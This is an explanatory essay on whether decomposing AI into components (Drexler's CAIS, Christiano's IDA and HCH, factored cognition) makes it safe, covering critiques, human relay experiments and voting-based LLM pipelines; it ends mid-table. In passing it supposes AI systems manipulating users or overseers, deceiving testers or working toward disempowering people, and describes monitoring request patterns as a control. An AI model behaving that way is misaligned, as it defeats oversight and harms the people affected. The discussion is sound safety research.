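# Is breaking an AI system into components enough to make it safe?

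## What is a decomposed AI system, and why might it be safer?

A decomposed AI system does a large job by splitting it into smaller ones, giving each to a separate program (or a separate run of the same program) and combining the results. Engineers have built ordinary software this way for decades, mainly because small parts are easier to write, test and replace. Some AI safety researchers also hope that a system made of many modest parts could become very capable as a whole while no single part has the knowledge, time or freedom to do serious harm. The two main proposals are Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), which the engineer Eric Drexler set out in 2019, and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a training scheme that Paul Christiano developed. Critics object that the parts are themselves trained models whose inner workings nobody understands.

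### Components, black boxes and interfaces

A trained model is a neural network, which is to say a long calculation governed by a very large set of adjustable numbers. No programmer writes the rules it follows. A training procedure nudges the numbers, over and over, until the outputs match a set of examples or earn a high score. The developers can afterwards inspect every number, but the numbers carry no labels, and for the most part nobody can say why a given input leads to a given output. A model in this condition is a black box: people can see what goes in and what comes out, and do not understand what happens in between. "Opacity is the norm, and interpretability is the exception," writes Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, the report that lays out CAIS. (Interpretability is the research that tries to explain what goes on inside a trained network.)

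A component is the smallest unit that a decomposed system treats as one step, usually a single call to a trained model with one input and one output. Designers sometimes call such a step atomic, which means only that the design does not divide it further. The model may still do a great deal of reasoning within that step.

Everything that components send each other passes through an interface, whether it is a question in plain English, a table of figures, or a string of numbers that no person can read. Since the components are closed, the interface is where an outsider can watch the system at work and a designer can decide what information each component receives.

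### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler describes how an AI of general ability can be a large and growing collection of services rather than a single machine with aims of its own. Each service performs a bounded task for a client, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or looking for faults in a design. The client may be a person or another service, since high-level services use lower-level ones. The collection counts as general because it can develop new services for tasks that its existing ones don't cover. Drexler expects the architecture to be "neither atomized nor monolithic". His main illustration is an engineering design system, in which one part converses with the customer, another turns the conversation into formal specifications, and a third proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. In 2023, Drexler revisited the report in *“Reframing Superintelligence”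 + LLMs + 4 years* and judged that the abstract model still fitted reality well, although language models had turned out quite unlike the technology he had anticipated. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* restates the central claim that structured workflows can steer even superintelligent-level capabilities, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, a newsletter on AI research, credits Drexler with having seen before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services.

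### Iterated distillation and amplification

IDA is an attempt to indirectly supervise tasks that are too large for a person to perform or judge, as Christiano and Amodei explain in OpenAI's description of the work. People usually teach a model a task by demonstrating it or by grading the model's attempts, and neither works for tasks this large. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier and managing the security of a large computer network. Developers can use an easier measure instead, such as reported user satisfaction, but a model that maximises it may learn to manipulate users.

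The scheme runs in a cycle. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises it, uses the example of a personal assistant. A person, H, first trains a model, A[0], to imitate how she would do the assistant's job. A[0] is no better at the job than H, but it is much faster, and she can run many copies at once. When a harder request comes in, H splits it among copies of A[0]. One finds a time for the client's team meetings, another works out what to order for lunch, another balances the client's budget, and H puts the answers together. In this step, called amplification, an overseer answers a hard question by delegating parts of it to copies of the current model.

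H and her copies do better work than H alone, but they are slow and expensive. The second step, distillation, deals with that: the developers train one new model, A[1], to produce directly what H and the copies produced together. A[1] then takes over as H's helper, the stronger team sets the standard for A[2], and the cycle repeats:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is the same person throughout, and only the helpers improve. The design resembles AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in which a network suggests moves, a search procedure uses the network many times to find better moves, and the network then trains to predict the search's choices. Go's rules determine who has won, but in IDA what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H divides questions and combines the replies.

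Christiano and colleagues start with a model that answers at random. At first H gets no useful help and answers the easy questions alone. The model learns to copy those answers, and H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones the model can answer. To save H time, the developers record her subquestions and final answers and train a second model to imitate her. That second model, working with copies of the first, then generates most of the training data. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written algorithm in place of H.

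### HCH and the fifteen-minute tree

Christiano also described an ideal that the cycle might approach, called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In the definition Pace quotes in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Nobody can build HCH, since it requires perfect imitation and endless copies. It describes what IDA would be imitating if every distillation lost nothing and the rounds never stopped.

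A finite version is easier to picture. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project of a non-profit that studied how to divide up deliberation, asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question, together with a hundred fast assistants who are copies of the reader and have 15 minutes each. Ten assistants are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the question is what could go wrong in building the design described in a hundred-page document. The person at the top cannot read a hundred pages in the time, so she asks ten subquestions, each about ten pages. Each of her assistants asks ten more, about single pages. One level further down the questions concern short passages, and at the fourth and last level each worker checks one claim and answers without further help. The jobs add up level by level:

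1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111

Everyone in the tree thinks for only 15 minutes, but together they do about 2,778 hours of work, or sixteen months of forty-hour weeks. If they worked at ordinary human speed and each sent out all ten subquestions at once, the answer would arrive after 75 minutes.

If each person delegates b subquestions and there are d levels of delegation, the total number of jobs is (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1), which grows very fast. With Ought's hundred assistants and the same four levels, there are more than 101 million jobs, which would take about 25 million hours. About 90% of the jobs in the smaller tree and 99% in the larger one are at the bottom level, where workers answer without delegating further.

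Running so many jobs for every question would take far too much computation, and distillation avoids this. Let A[0] imitate one person working for 15 minutes. A[1] then imitates a person with ten such helpers, which makes 11 jobs. A[2] stands for 111 jobs, A[3] for 1,111, and A[4] for the whole tree of 11,111. Each round of training needs only one person and ten calls to the latest model, so the full tree is never run. This assumes that the imitation is perfect and that people can split hard questions into pieces of this kind. The second assumption is the hypothesis of factored cognition, which is that many workers can do hard thinking together even if each sees little of the whole. A separate series of posts, also titled *Factored Cognition*, distinguishes a subproblem from a mere part of a large problem, and this distinction suggests one source of difficulty. The rated load of a beam is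 a subproblem, since someone can look it up while knowing nothing about the building. The middle third of a proof is often only a part, because it makes little sense without the rest.

### The safety benefits hoped for

The most obvious benefit is that people can check each piece. Someone who audits one job in the tree has to read only a question, at most ten subquestions with their answers, and a conclusion. Drexler similarly argues that developers can test a service on its own and in varied settings, and can reuse one that has proved reliable. He adds that these tests are easier to interpret than tests of a single agent with broad goals, because such an agent might have a reason to deceive its testers. Separate components can also check one another if they are really independent. For example, one service may propose a design, a second may criticise it and a third may try to break it.

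Each piece also works with little context. Ought describes small, mostly context-free contributions from agents "who don't know the big picture". A worker who receives one claim from one page of a document cannot easily steer the final recommendation, because she does not know what the recommendation is about. Drexler relies on the similar principle that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however the components encode their messages. This applies only if the information is absent from the component's training as well as from its current input.

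Limiting a component's task and resources should also make it safer. A translation service, for example, translates a text and then stops, so long-term planning would not help it do its job. Designers can cap the computing power a component uses, limit its size, and restart it from a saved state so that it carries no memory from one job to the next. Drexler argues that competition reinforces these limits, because developers who optimise a component for speed and cost will remove whatever does not serve the task, leaving it no spare time to think about world domination.

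Communication between components is easier to read in IDA than in CAIS. When components exchange questions and answers in ordinary language, a person can follow the record of which subquestions each question led to and what replies they received. Drexler does not require such a record for CAIS, and even suggests matching tasks to services using long strings of numbers that encode their meaning. He proposes monitoring the pattern of requests instead. If a system that organises food production calls on services for cooking and delivery, there is no cause for concern, but a call to services for synthesising neurotoxins should set off an alarm, even if every component is opaque.

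IDA's supporters also hope that if every copy makes each small decision as a conscientious human assistant would, H and the copies together will stay faithful to the user's interests while far exceeding what a person could do. Drexler is more cautious about what structure can achieve. He presents his measures as a list of options and does not claim that any of them is sufficient.

### Task decomposition and cognitive decomposition

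Decomposition can mean two different things. Task decomposition divides a job into subtasks and gives each one to a whole model. Cognitive decomposition divides the thinking itself into steps that people can follow, so that little of it happens inside any black box.

Under task decomposition, one model receives the design document's chapter on the roof with an instruction to list the risks. All the reading and reasoning that produces the list happens inside that call. Under cognitive decomposition, the system breaks the work into separate questions: what load the main beam will carry, what load it can bear, and whether the first exceeds the second. The reasoning is in the exchange, so a person who reads it can see why the beam is on the list. The number of components does not determine which kind of decomposition a system uses, since three calls can be enough for cognitive decomposition and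 a system with ten thousand calls still uses task decomposition if the reasoning in each one is out of sight.

CAIS, as Drexler describes it, is task decomposition. He expects engineers to divide services quite finely, but he expects the parts to remain opaque. In his "piecewise-opaque systems", people understand what each part is for but not how it works.

IDA is harder to classify. During amplification it looks like cognitive decomposition, with a person choosing the subquestions and a readable record of every step. Distillation then trains a single model to give the answer directly. Christiano and colleagues say that the hierarchy is "discarded as an artifact of training", and that the finished model may solve the task in a way unrelated to the steps H used. A[4] would give in one call the answer that the tree reached through 11,111 jobs, with no record of those jobs. H can still ask copies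 of A[4] ten questions and read the replies, but this gives only one readable layer, because H can't see how each copy reached its reply. Christiano and colleagues count the model's freedom to depart from the tree as an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

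## Why might CAIS and IDA not break thinking up far enough?

CAIS and IDA both stop dividing the work when they reach a trained model whose inner workings nobody understands. Some critics think this is too early, because whatever makes a capable AI system dangerous may remain inside the pieces.

### The objection in four steps

Nobody appears to have made the whole objection against CAIS and IDA together by name. Its parts come from several people, most of whom had only one of the proposals in mind, or trained networks in general. Assembled, the argument runs as follows:

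1. CAIS and IDA both stop dividing at a trained model whose reasoning nobody can follow.
2. If each model does only a little of the thinking, the whole system is too weak to be worth using.
3. If a model does a lot of the thinking, it is dangerous by itself.
4. So safety requires people to understand what happens inside the model, or to replace it with parts they do understand.

Drexler and Christiano both grant the first step in their own descriptions of CAIS and IDA, so it is hardly in dispute. The argument depends on the claims that weak components are useless and that strong ones are dangerous. Even if both claims are true, a component might do enough to be useful but too little to be dangerous. Whether such a middle size exists depends on two quantities.

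### The smallest useful piece and the largest safe piece

Let u be the smallest useful piece, meaning the least work per component at which the whole system is still capable enough to be worth using. Let s be the largest safe piece, meaning the most work a component can do before it could be dangerous to rely on it without understanding its inside. A designer can then choose any size x for which

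u ≤ x ≤ s

and the objection comes down to the claim that u is greater than s, so that no such size exists.

Suppose, for example, that models are safe only on pieces of work that would take a skilled person an hour or less. If the system needs eight-hour pieces, no size works, because any piece big enough is unsafe. If ten-minute pieces are enough, the designer can choose any size from ten minutes to an hour, and the objection fails.

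A single large piece is enough to cause trouble. Suppose that 11,110 of the 11,111 jobs in the tree described earlier take ten minutes each, but one of them (having the idea for a new mechanism, say) takes eight hours and nobody can find a way to split it. The smallest useful piece is then eight hours, however small the others are. More exactly, every way of splitting a job has a largest piece, and u is the size of that piece in the split that keeps it smallest:

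u = min over D of (largest piece in D)

where D ranges over all the splits that do the job well enough at an acceptable cost.

The pieces in IDA also grow with each round. If each job takes fifteen minutes and uses ten helpers, one call to A[1] does two and three-quarter hours' worth of work, and one call to A[2] does nearly 28 hours' worth. If the safe limit were one hour, A[1] would already exceed it. IDA's supporters must therefore argue that the limit rises each round because the overseer who checks each new model has stronger help than before.

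Researchers can answer the objection in three ways. They can make the smallest useful piece smaller by finding better ways to split hard thinking. They can make the largest safe piece larger by training components that are trustworthy or by limiting what components can do. Or they can learn how a component works, since the safe limit applies only to components that nobody understands. They can also combine these approaches. In the invented example, if better training raises the safe size from one hour to three, researchers only need to bring the useful size down from eight hours to three.

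Components that are each small enough to be safe alone may still form a dangerous system. In *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, a 2022 conversation, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture agree that a model with just a notepad could in principle work towards disempowering everyone without representing anywhere inside itself that it is doing so.

### Yudkowsky's challenge to IDA

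Both halves of the dilemma appear in a 2018 exchange between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky listed his objections to IDA, warning that he might be attacking a straw version of it, and Christiano answered them point by point. Yudkowsky expected that developers attempting IDA would never get started if they waited for enough computing power and human data. If they went ahead with weak AIs imitating humans, the attempt would "just plain fail", and if they used a superintelligence, it would "just plain kill you".

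Yudkowsky argued against weak pieces with the example of agents who each run for one day, know arithmetic in the morning and can get as far as algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes. A person can grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he knew of no comparable metaphor that would let someone without calculus use this method in a design. He thought the agents could invent it only by carrying out the steps of some larger program that none of them understood, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever discover fire or invent the wheel.

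The limit is one day because the model learns from examples of people at work, and nobody could collect enough examples that each took a month. Yudkowsky was much less worried about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, which he thought could do nice things. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. He didn't think this was a serious limit, because he expected even people who each had little time to converge on good enough answers eventually.

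Yudkowsky doubted that too, and explained why with a variation on AlphaGo, which Christiano had offered as a model of amplification. Suppose a network chooses somewhat better moves when it runs for longer. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, lets the second run for 200 more, and repeats the process. If the original network would eventually stop improving however long it ran, so will its successors, because nothing outside the process checks whether their moves are good. IDA has no equivalent of the rules of Go to provide that check, so Yudkowsky argued that it can get no further than H and her copies could by thinking longer.

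Christiano replied to the Hessian-free example that the obvious way to settle it was to run the experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, but he thought amplification could eventually do things that seemed harder to him, and he wanted Yudkowsky to name simpler tasks on which they would predict different results. He called the dispute "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work". They disagreed about how small a piece of thinking can be and still be useful, and neither of them had measured it. Yudkowsky's example makes it plausible that some ideas need one mind to hold a lot at once, but it doesn't show that a day is too short for them, or that a well-organised group couldn't build up the missing concepts over many days and pass them on.

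The case against strong pieces starts from an advantage Yudkowsky admired in the scheme: if a model imitated a trustworthy person exactly, its outputs would have exactly the properties that the person's have. This would avoid what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. A developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but can't so easily check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. An exact imitation wouldn't add such extras, because the person wouldn't have added them.

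But imitating something exactly is harder than outperforming it. A person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Building a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier than building one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. Yudkowsky concluded that a model able to imitate a person perfectly for a day would probably be smarter than anyone alive, and that IDA would therefore need a superintelligence before it could begin. Developers could settle for a looser imitation, but the protection might then disappear quickly. If the only requirement is that people can't tell the model from a person, the model may have any harmful property that people can't detect.

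This is a problem for the invented numbers, because they measure the size of a task but not the ability of the model doing it. A model that can do ten minutes of work just as a person would may be able to do far more. If so, cutting the work into smaller pieces would not make the components weaker, and there might be no safe size. How widely this argument applies depends on how exactly the model has to imitate a person.

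Christiano replied that it didn't have to be exact. He thought perfect imitation was implausible and said he had never meant to rely on it. His imitations could make mistakes all over the place, so long as they were not pursuing harmful ends of their own and so long as being less clever didn't make them less safe. Amplification would then have to make up for the lost competence. To keep harmful ends out, he relied on two further pieces of research, both of which he considered hard:

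- In informed oversight, a stronger overseer gets some insight into the thinking of the model it supervises, for example through a second model that shares its internal numbers and produces explanations. The overseer can then tell when the model has chosen an action for a bad side effect.
- In work on reliability, developers look for situations in which the model would behave badly, prove that there are none, or understand enough of its internals to see why it won't.

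If Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible, Christiano said, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

Both lines of research involve looking inside the model. Christiano therefore accepted much of the critics' conclusion before most of them had written it down, and he also said he had become more optimistic about verification and transparency. He differs from them over who should inspect the model. In IDA, decomposition is supposed to produce an overseer strong enough to inspect the next model. A failure to split up hard thinking would therefore weaken the inspection as well as the system's answers.

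Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about efficiency, which matters because splitting a system further doesn't make the smallest useful piece any smaller if the result is too inefficient to use. Yudkowsky had understood an earlier version of the plan to involve a million AI predictors of human behaviour, in the hope that at least one was honest. Developers would find questions on which the predictors disagreed, see what a real person did, and discard the predictors that had been wrong. He roughly estimated, and admitted he was unsure, that this would take about 14 million samples, each a person thinking for a day, and perhaps that many for every bad predictor. Christiano thought a small fixed number per bad predictor would be enough, but by then he had grown pessimistic about this kind of plan for other reasons. He agreed that a system a million times slower than its rivals would be hopeless,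 and thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly too much, whereas Yudkowsky was prepared to consider a slowdown of about twentyfold.

Yudkowsky also objected that a system made of good parts may not itself be good. He compared the tree of helpers to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written rules. She can't use those replies to order the dish she wants. In the same way, kind people who each perform one step of a vast calculation can't steer it towards good ends if none of them understands what it is for. Worse, they might unknowingly carry out a search for whatever wins their own approval, and the search might learn to manipulate them.

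Christiano said he had never argued that a system must be good because its parts are good. He thought AI systems become misaligned because of particular pressures in how people optimise them. He wanted to start with weak agents free of harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that added none, and repeat the process. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, which would put everyone "back to square one".

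Yudkowsky ended by listing what would make him take the scheme seriously as a practical plan. Developers would need AIs able to learn such imitations before some other AI project ended in disaster. The imitations would have to stay good despite being imperfect. Together they would have to be powerful enough to end the danger from other projects, and the goodness of the parts would still have to determine what the whole did. Developers would also need a reason to trust the AI doing the imitating, and Yudkowsky asked why they couldn't use that same method to align a powerful AI directly. Without all this, he thought, IDA could not produce an aligned general AI unless its developers already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real, but said that most of them would also affect other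 approaches, including MIRI's own theoretical work.

### The same dilemma for AI services

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) appeared in January, soon after Drexler's 2019 report, and came from a reader who had discussed the ideas with him several times and doubted many of his conclusions.

 

Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of Drexler's report addresses the worry that each service must be dangerous because it is superintelligent at its own task. Its answer is the argument described earlier, that bounded tasks and strong optimisation leave a service no room for long-term plans. If that is right, a service can do very demanding work and stay safe, so safe components can be large.

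Nate Soares, also of MIRI, stated the dilemma for services outright in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). If developers split AI systems into separate services, he expects one of two results. Either the services miss the heart of intelligence and don't matter, or there is "enough AGI in one of your siloes" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) to bring back the whole problem of making an AI safe. One such service would be enough, like the single eight-hour job among thousands of short ones. Soares was summarising his views and said he was not trying to argue for them in full, and he was answering his own paraphrase of Drexler. He states the objection clearly but adds no new evidence that the middle size is missing.

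Soares also expects that, even if people and narrow services could do useful work together, developers elsewhere would build undivided systems whose abilities grew faster, and that those systems would cause a catastrophe first. On this view, "worth using" means strong enough to protect the world from less careful projects, a much higher standard than being useful to a customer. The smallest useful piece of thinking could be ten minutes long by the customer's standard and eight hours long by Soares's.

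Drexler replied that Soares's passage confuses the features of the AI services model. He has never made safety depend on keeping every component weak, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes structured workflows that steer superintelligent-level capabilities. He rejects the claim that a strong component must be dangerous by itself. His recent work also casts some doubt on the claim that weak components are useless. According to *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, coordinated small models could outcompete large ones on narrow tasks. But this would help most with tasks that are already narrow, and Soares doubts that the hardest work can be made narrow.

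### Who wants to open the box?

The demand that people understand how a system works comes mostly from outside CAIS and IDA. Alex Flint argued in *Search versus design* (2020) that testing a system from the outside is enough only for simple artefacts, and that people can trust a sophisticated one only if they can take it apart and see how it works. In 2023, Conjecture proposed building bounded systems from simpler parts, minimising "Magic", its term for computation that nobody understands, and recording where it remains. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024), Leahy and Alfour complain that developers can test each small part of an ordinary program in isolation but not the parts of a neural network.

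These objections are compatible with decomposition in general. Conjecture mainly criticizes large models trained end to end, and it lists Ought and, to a degree, Christiano among those who have proposed similar ideas. Soares supports interpretability research but doubts that it will solve the hardest problems without some other plan. Someone can therefore accept the dilemma and still doubt that understanding the components' internals is enough, or want to understand those internals without believing that every useful component is dangerous.

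Conjecture also gives a reason to look inside a system even if some size of piece is both safe and useful. Developers can't tell in advance when a seemingly harmless system will become dangerous, and people were still discovering abilities in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, long after its release. Suppose the safe limit is one hour and ten-minute pieces are enough to be useful. If testing from the outside can only place the limit somewhere between five minutes and ten hours, the designer can't tell that a system built from ten-minute pieces is safe.

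## Can small, weak components add up to a capable system?

Yudkowsky doubted that many short-lived workers could invent anything difficult, and Christiano replied that the obvious way to find out was to try. Researchers began testing this later the same year, using people in place of models. People were a sensible substitute because IDA starts from a model that imitates a person working for a short time.

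### The factored cognition hypothesis

Goldhaber and Evans explain in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020) that for factored cognition to work, the subtasks must be small, self-contained, interpretable and easier than the original task. A worker who receives part of a hard physics problem should be able to solve that part without having seen the whole problem, or even knowing that it concerns physics. In most teamwork, by contrast, colleagues know what they are making.

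The hypothesis is about ability and leaves safety aside, since a tree of entirely trustworthy workers might still fail to answer the question.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took turns working on 40 problems from Project Euler, a website of math puzzles that people solve by writing code. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and start a program. A second player, new to the problem, then continued from those notes and code for another ten minutes, and so on until someone computed the right answer. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem.

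The volunteers solved four of the 40 problems in 48 hours of total work. This result is better than it looks because each problem got little time. The average problem received about seven ten-minute turns, or 72 minutes of work, and 15 problems reached no more than five volunteers. Many of the chains stopped before one person working alone would have had time to finish.

Some did run long enough to show what goes wrong. In the longest, 41 players spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers and made a good deal of progress. But one line of their program recorded the first digit of a number wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the problem and a fairly large program, which nobody could do in ten minutes. In another problem, the players' answer was off by one part in a hundred million,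 so it didn't count as correct. The players on Prize Strings, however, quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer.

One volunteer later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading it took the whole turn. The same volunteer got furthest when an earlier player had left a task that made sense on its own, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players also started labelling their notes, without being told to, so that their successors would know what to skip.

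Goldhaber and Evans concluded that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than the usual way of working, but said they had not made a rigorous comparison. Goldhaber later added that he couldn't tell whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software. The relay was also an imperfect test of the hypothesis, because players could see the whole problem and everything their predecessors had written, and they used up their minutes reading. A worker in one of Ought's trees would see only a single subquestion. But somebody has to write that subquestion, also within a few minutes, and the relay players found it hard to write good ones.

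### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought went on to build software for real trees of subtasks, in which each person sees only one subtask. It also ran a narrower experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), on short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. If a participant finds an implausible step in the argument for a false claim, the group can reject the claim even though none of them has read the review.

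A tree of depth zero contains only the claim, and judgements at that depth were no better than chance. Ought found that judgements of trees with one or two layers of supporting steps beat chance across a range of settings. So people with very little context together recovered something that none of them could have known alone. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

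This result is more relevant to oversight than to invention, because the judges were checking arguments that someone else had already written and split into steps. Nobody had to come up with an argument one small piece at a time.

### The infinite bureaucracy

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought in 2019 that the relay experiments were bound to fail, and in 2022 he explained why in a piece he described as deliberately one-sided and harsher than his considered opinion. He argued that HCH is an infinitely large bureaucracy, and that bureaucracies think badly. Its supporters expect it to do better because all its members are trying to help. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are trying to help too, and that their organisations fail because coordination is hard and work rarely divides cleanly between people.

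A business owner knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth would expect an owner who knew both to write a better contract than the two of them together. He had seen the same thing in software companies, where a designer who can program does far better than a designer and a programmer working together. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but he saw no good general solution.

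An engineer who replied to him said that ten people can design a better device than one, but that in his experience they have to keep explaining things to each other until they share most of their understanding of the project. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear when someone notices that the customer never needed the feature. He thought that using a hundred people instead, each with a tenth of the time, would wreck the project. This is a better argument than the comparison with bureaucracies, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives or on the price of labour. In a tree of subquestions, the worker who receives the question about the laser has no reason to know that the algorithm exists.

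Wei Dai, himself a sceptic about HCH, thought that Wentworth was inferring too much from human institutions. Economic theories attribute most of the inefficiency of organisations to their members' differing interests, and copies of one person would share the same interests. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who wanted the same things and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Finding out how much of a burden something is for a colleague takes work even when she is honest.

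Rohin Shah, who had summarised Drexler's report, offered several more differences:

- Developers would train the copies to do a task, so the copies needn't have the other wants that people bring to work.
- One model fills every position. Teaching an elaborate way of working to a million copies therefore costs no more than teaching it to one, while an organisation has to train each employee.
- A hundred rounds of IDA with two subquestions each would approximate an organisation of 2^100 workers, or about 10^30, which could use methods that no human organisation has tried.

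Wentworth accepted the point about training. He thought it should play a much bigger part in the proposals, and that people should test it on human teams at once. He was not persuaded by the point about size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

They also interpreted the relay differently. A participant had told Wentworth that players mostly repeated each other's work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. That can't be true of every chain, given what happened with Prize Strings. Shah had predicted something similar before anyone played. He expected the relay to take over fifty times as long as he would alone on one hard problem, which meant more than 1,500 players. For a 45-minute problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would just work out the answer. Since he expected the failure and remained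 hopeful about IDA, the failure couldn't have changed his mind much. Another defender of IDA accepted that a small group of people could not solve the hardest exercise in a textbook none of them had read, at least without extra tricks such as automatic methods of splitting up the problem, but thought IDA might still succeed. If so, no affordable experiment on people will refute the hypothesis.

When someone objected that companies obviously achieve more than individuals, Wentworth agreed that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show, but noted that a hundred people also put in a hundred times as many hours. He argued that IDA requires much more, because people must be able to divide every problem on the way to safe AI without missing something crucial. A single problem that can't be divided this way would make the plan fail, just as a single indivisible eight-hour job means the smallest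 useful piece is eight hours long.

This makes both sides hard to convince. When workers succeed, we learn only that one more task can be divided. If they fail, other workers might still find a way to divide it. Wentworth has not identified a necessary problem that can't be divided, and Shah has not shown that there is none. Another reply to Wentworth was that the helpers in later rounds of IDA are much more capable than the people they started from, so we learn little about them from humans who work for ten minutes each. That may well make the system useful, but it does so by making the pieces larger, so the limit on how large a piece can safely be applies again.

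### Early tests on GPT-3

Language models made it cheap to run the experiment without human workers, who get tired and bored. EleutherAI, a research group that builds and studies open language models, ran it on GPT-3 with nested arithmetic problems such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. In one condition, the model was given ten worked examples showing every intermediate step and wrote out its own steps. In another, it was given only example problems with their answers and had to answer immediately.

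For the simplest sums, GPT-3 was right 66% of the time when it wrote out steps and 15% when it didn't. With three levels of nesting, the figures were 17% and 2%. Writing steps also gives a model more computation, so the researchers tried padding the direct questions with blank spaces to the same length. This made the answers slightly worse, so GPT-3 apparently needed the intermediate results and not just the extra computation.

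In these tests, a single run wrote every step and had access to all of them, so there was little division of labour. A second set of tests came closer to a tree. GPT-3 received a function defined in terms of other functions, made separate queries for the values it needed, and combined the replies. Accuracy rose from 2.8% to 22% on the easiest problems but only from 0% to 0.9% on the hardest, because one mistake anywhere in the tree makes the final answer wrong.

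On word problems, GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22% whether or not it saw worked examples, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. EleutherAI suggested that the examples left out the hard part, which is getting from a story about a train to the calculation that answers it. GPT-3 is far behind current models and its scores are only of historical interest, but the split between carrying out a calculation and knowing which one to carry out has lasted longer.

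### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system that used a small language model to make over a million moves in a row without an error. (LLM stands for large language model.) The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. Models that researchers had tested earlier that year, writing out the whole solution in one run, could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves, but their success rate dropped to zero as more disks were added. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, and every move had to be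 correct, as noted by Cognizant (2025), the company whose laboratory ran the project.

Each call to the model dealt with one move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model replied with a move and the new position, which went into the prompt for the next move. The system collected replies for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, which took at least three calls per move and more than 3.1 million in total.

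The model was gpt-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, which does not do the long private reasoning that newer models do before they answer. Meyerson and colleagues chose it after testing several models on a sample of moves and estimating what the whole job would cost with each, including the extra votes that a less accurate model needs. Although gpt-4.1-mini was neither the cheapest proprietary model per word nor the most accurate, it saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

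### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that the model gives the right answer to a step with probability p, and that whenever it is wrong it gives the same wrong answer. Votes arrive one at a time until one answer is k ahead. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is

p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w

Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image sequence, which has probability

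(1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w

Dividing one by the other gives (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever w is. Since every sequence has a mirror image, the right answer's total chance of winning must also be (p/(1 − p))^k times the wrong answer's. The two chances add up to 1, and therefore

P(one step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of getting all s steps right is this number multiplied by itself s times:

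P(all s steps right) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

A model that is right 99% of the time on each step would have these chances on a task of a million steps:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance of a million right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
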